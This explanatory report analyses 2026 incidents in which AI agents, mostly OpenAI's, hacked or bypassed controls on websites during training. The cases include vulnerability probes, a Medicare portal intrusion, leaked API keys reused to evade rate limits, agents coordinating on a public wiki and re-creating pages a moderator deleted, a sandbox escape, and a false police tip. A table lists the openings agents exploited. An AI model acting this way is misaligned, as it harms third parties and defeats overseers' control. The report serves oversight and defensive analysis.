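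The cases that began with a search for information are better evidence of whether agents choose to hack. Transluce, a research lab that studies AI oversight, found three of them in the records of urlquery.net, a security service that scans web addresses. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, the data provider Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare after ordinary methods failed.

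Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* reports that agents looking for a photograph at the university sent seven requests that tested for vulnerabilities after normal requests failed. At Data USA, an agent looking for education data ran into errors and then made 12 such requests. At the Australian institute, agents encountered anti-bot measures on the main website and downloaded a public file from a pre-production server instead.

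In all three cases, the agents tried a permitted method first, as they did in most of the shortcut cases that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed. Their hacking attempts were brief. If an attempt takes an agent almost no effort and nobody penalizes it, even a 1% chance of success can make it worth trying. An agent that reasons from its goal would therefore try a few attacks and move on. An agent with a learned habit of probing when it gets stuck might do the same, so these records don't show which explanation is correct.

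Cable and colleagues also can't show that every attempt failed, because they saw only the activity that passed through urlquery.net's public scans. They note that agents could have succeeded through private scans or another route. They had no access to the agents' instructions either, so they inferred the tasks from the data the agents requested.

The inference is especially strong for a later finding by Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026). In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, they matched requests to a US Department of Education website with a question in DeepSearchQA, Google's public test of web research. The question asks which of four states had the highest ratio of school counselors to students reported as victims of race-related harassment or bullying. The agents requested the same school year, measure and states as the question. They sent more than 200,000 requests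 on 17 June, including a crude and unsuccessful attempt to bypass the site's normal filters. The question does not call for hacking, and its answer comes from public data.

Another set of 899 requests went to Library and Archives Canada for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Thirteen of them (1.4%) contained an attack. That share doesn't measure how likely an agent is to hack, because one agent can send hundreds of requests, and nobody knows how many agents were involved or how many of them met an obstacle.

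On 18 June, an OpenAI model that was researching medicines online during training got into Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, said it had reached both public and non-public files. The government said the portal held only aggregate statistics and the agent had obtained no personal information. OpenAI confirmed the access, acknowledging that its models "took actions we did not intend", but it is unclear how the agent reached the non-public files. It may have forced its way past a control, or it may have found files that someone had left unprotected.

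### A wiki as a message board

Agents also made unauthorized use of sites they didn't need to break into. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, summarizes an investigation by four researchers into DSEWiki, a dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI's agents were working on web research questions, apparently with a time limit, and left answers for one another on the wiki. They began posting on 24 May. A moderator removed the material on 2 June, but from 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. When they noticed someone was deleting pages, they made backup copies.

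This doesn't clearly count as intrusion, because outsiders could edit the wiki. But the agents had evidence that a person objected to their pages, and they treated the deletions as a technical problem.

It is unclear how so many agents settled on the same obscure site. Willison suggests that reinforcement learning may have taught later versions of the model where to look, because agents that found the shared answers would have scored better. Cable and colleagues see a similar progression in the urlquery.net records. In November 2025, agents may have used the service only to look things up, though the researchers are less confident that this activity came from the same agents. By March, agents were using it to get around access limits, and by May they were trying to hack. The researchers say this is consistent with learning over several training runs but doesn't prove it. More capable models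 or harder questions could have produced the same sequence.

Agents that seemed to come from the same group also collected access keys that people had left in public and used them to download FBI crime statistics. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, quotes the researchers cautioning that the agents did not enter a private FBI database. The statistics were public, and almost anyone could have obtained a key. The agents got around a limit on automated access by using other people's keys.

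### Which cases OpenAI has confirmed

OpenAI has confirmed that its agents were responsible for the wiki activity and the Medicare access. It also confirmed that they were responsible for all three cases in Transluce's first report, according to a New York Times article quoted in Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026). Transluce had linked only the Data USA and Australian institute cases to the company, so OpenAI's confirmation established that its agents were also behind the attempt on the university.

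The evidence on the Department of Education is strong but circumstantial. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", and their timing and methods resemble confirmed activity. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents accessed US government websites in unexpected ways, but it reported no evidence of a compromise. *OpenAI Says Its Models Searched GitHub for Leaked API Keys During Training* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the same kind of behaviour about a week after the researchers' findings on the FBI keys, which makes their attribution more likely.

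Cable and colleagues do not confidently attribute the Canadian attempts to OpenAI, and the company said it was reviewing the findings. Zenity Labs' *URL Laundering by Rogue Agents* describes further messages that resemble those on the wiki. About a third of them concern targets that the original investigation didn't mention, including the result of a South African cycle race. Nobody has confirmed where the messages came from.

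The confirmed cases happened in OpenAI's training and evaluation, where agents may have had different time limits, instructions and monitoring from those in its products. None of these research tasks came from an ordinary customer, but customers often ask agents to find a statistic or a photograph, so the tasks are closer to everyday use than a hacking test is.

### The openings agents used

Agents rarely needed a sophisticated attack in these cases. A zero-day was important in the escape that led to Hugging Face, but most of the successful intrusions in the table relied on weak passwords, publicly exposed credentials or basic flaws. The table below compares the main openings with the conditions in which companies and consumers usually run agents.

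| Opening | Where it mattered | Company use | Consumer use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Almost every case | Common | Common |
| Misconfigured isolation | Irregular's tests | Possible wherever a company relies on a sandbox | Less relevant, since many agents work directly in a user's accounts |
| Exposed or weak credentials | Google, Anthropic, AISI and the FBI data | Common | Possible, especially through saved logins |
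| Shared services | The wiki, public scanning services and the Hugging Face attack | Common where agents share storage, tools or logins | Possible through public websites |
| Long running times | AISI's most serious case and the Hugging Face attack | Possible, but costly | Less common |
| Disabled safeguards | AISI's test and the Hugging Face attack | Unusual with closed models; possible with open-weight ones | Unusual with closed models; possible with open-weight ones |

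Internet access is the hardest of these to remove, because agents need it for much of their useful work. Letting an agent read the web but not change anything is a sensible compromise. Willison infers that OpenAI tried this with the agents that used the wiki. The agents found sites where the restriction didn't work, and another company that limits its agents to reading web pages could run into the same problem.

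Credentials are easier to deal with. A company that runs an agent can remove access tokens from files the agent doesn't need and give each token as few permissions as possible. Exposed credentials have already led to serious damage in ordinary company use, in the case of the deleted database. These precautions don't help if the credential belongs to someone else, as with the FBI keys. The company can't remove a stranger's password from a public website, though it can forbid the agent from using it.

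Agents can also create openings for each other. Sol used a token that another developer's agent had exposed. According to Nolan, agents in the FBI case sent their queries through a Vanderbilt University page that published its traffic, and one person's access key ended up in a public log. When agents share a service, one agent's discovery can become available to hundreds of others, so the chance that any of them finds an opening matters more than the average agent's chance.

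Closing a single opening helps less than one might expect, because an agent may still come across another. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent could come across four independent openings, each present in 5% of runs. At least one would be present in about 18.5% of runs, and closing one completely would only reduce this to about 14%. The agents at the Australian institute, for example, tried another server when they met a barrier on the main website.

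A slow response to an alert also gives an agent an opening. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports the state's allegation that on 20 September an agent in training escaped its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before people intervened. No court has tested the claim, but if it is accurate, OpenAI's monitoring worked much better than its procedure for stopping a run.

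Long running times and disabled filters are mostly found in testing and research, but simple break-ins like the one in the gym case require neither. ASD addresses its advice on that case to families as well as businesses and government.

An agent can also cause harm without any security flaw. On 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it filled in a Philadelphia police form and indicated that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The tip went into a spam folder and never reached the police. The form was open to everyone and nothing blocked the agent's task, so a need to overcome an obstacle or acquire resources doesn't explain what it did.

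### Why incident counts don't give a rate

The number of incidents that the public learns about depends on much more than how agents behave:

Published incidents = runs × incidents per run × share detected × share disclosed

Propensity affects only the second factor, which also depends on opportunity and capability. A rise in published incidents could also come from heavier use, better monitoring or greater openness.

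Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents. Her unnamed sources described steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, a much broader category than breaches. It includes failed attempts, improvised message boards and tests in which the companies tried to provoke bad behaviour. Most of the incidents are not known to have caused harm.

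The sources also said that companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs, or more. Without a more precise total, the number of incidents doesn't show how often agents misbehave. For example, 20,000 incidents, with no more than one per run, would mean that agents misbehaved in 10% of runs if there were 200,000 runs, but in 0.1% if there were 20 million.

Anthropic's document on its Claude Opus 5.5 model reports that the model tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5% of runs of a test it couldn't complete any other way. This is some evidence that current agents don't usually hack when they have no other way to succeed. However, Anthropic designed the test and reported the result itself, and a different model or a longer task might give a different rate.

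California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had told investigators of more than 80 cases in which it lost control of its agents but had made only 27 public. IBTimes UK points out that the larger figure is not a count of successful attacks, and the allegations remain unproven. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) also reports the state's claim that OpenAI answered its demand for information with a 14-page letter about facts already public and did not hand over the documents.

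Detection depends heavily on where agents leave traces. Transluce found its cases because the agents had used services that keep public records of web requests. The wiki's history was also public. An agent that attacks a private company directly may leave no record that outside researchers can search. Researchers have also mostly looked for activity that resembles OpenAI's confirmed cases, which makes further OpenAI cases easier to recognize than those of other developers.

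Differences in detection can distort comparisons between developers. For example, two developers' agents might each cause 100 incidents. If one developer detects 80, the other detects 20, and each publishes half of what it finds, the public will see 40 incidents from the first and 10 from the second, and may wrongly conclude that the first developer's agents are more dangerous.

Developers also decide what to disclose and when. Google confirmed its May incidents in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. OpenAI informed the Australian agency responsible for the Medicare portal on 10 September, 12 weeks after the intrusion. OpenAI treated the wiki activity as an example of misalignment already documented in its research, but handled the breach of Hugging Face through its usual process for security incidents, according to SiliconANGLE. The distinction has some logic, since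 editing an open wiki is different from compromising a company's servers. But it meant that OpenAI told neither the wiki's owner nor the public about behaviour that also contributed to the more serious attack.

Willison quotes a less favourable explanation from Reuters. Four people familiar with the matter said that attempts to widen OpenAI's investigation had met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. The sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't settle the disagreement.

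OpenAI has since begun notifying organizations whose security its models may have bypassed or whose services they may have disrupted, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). It has also published anonymous summaries that include "agent spam", its term for unwanted posts by agents on other people's sites. By October, it had notified more than 100 organizations and was searching about 50 petabytes of data, according to The Standard's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. A search this large will probably find more old incidents, so the published total could keep rising even if OpenAI's newer agents behave better.

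OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls the Hugging Face attack the most severe case the company has identified. This may well be true, but it covers only what OpenAI has found so far, in a review it controls.

In November, OpenAI agreed to give four outside organizations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) access to its internal systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that assessors will receive material such as training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models, depending on what each evaluation requires. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. An assessor with complete records of such a run could count how often agents came across an opening and did not use it.
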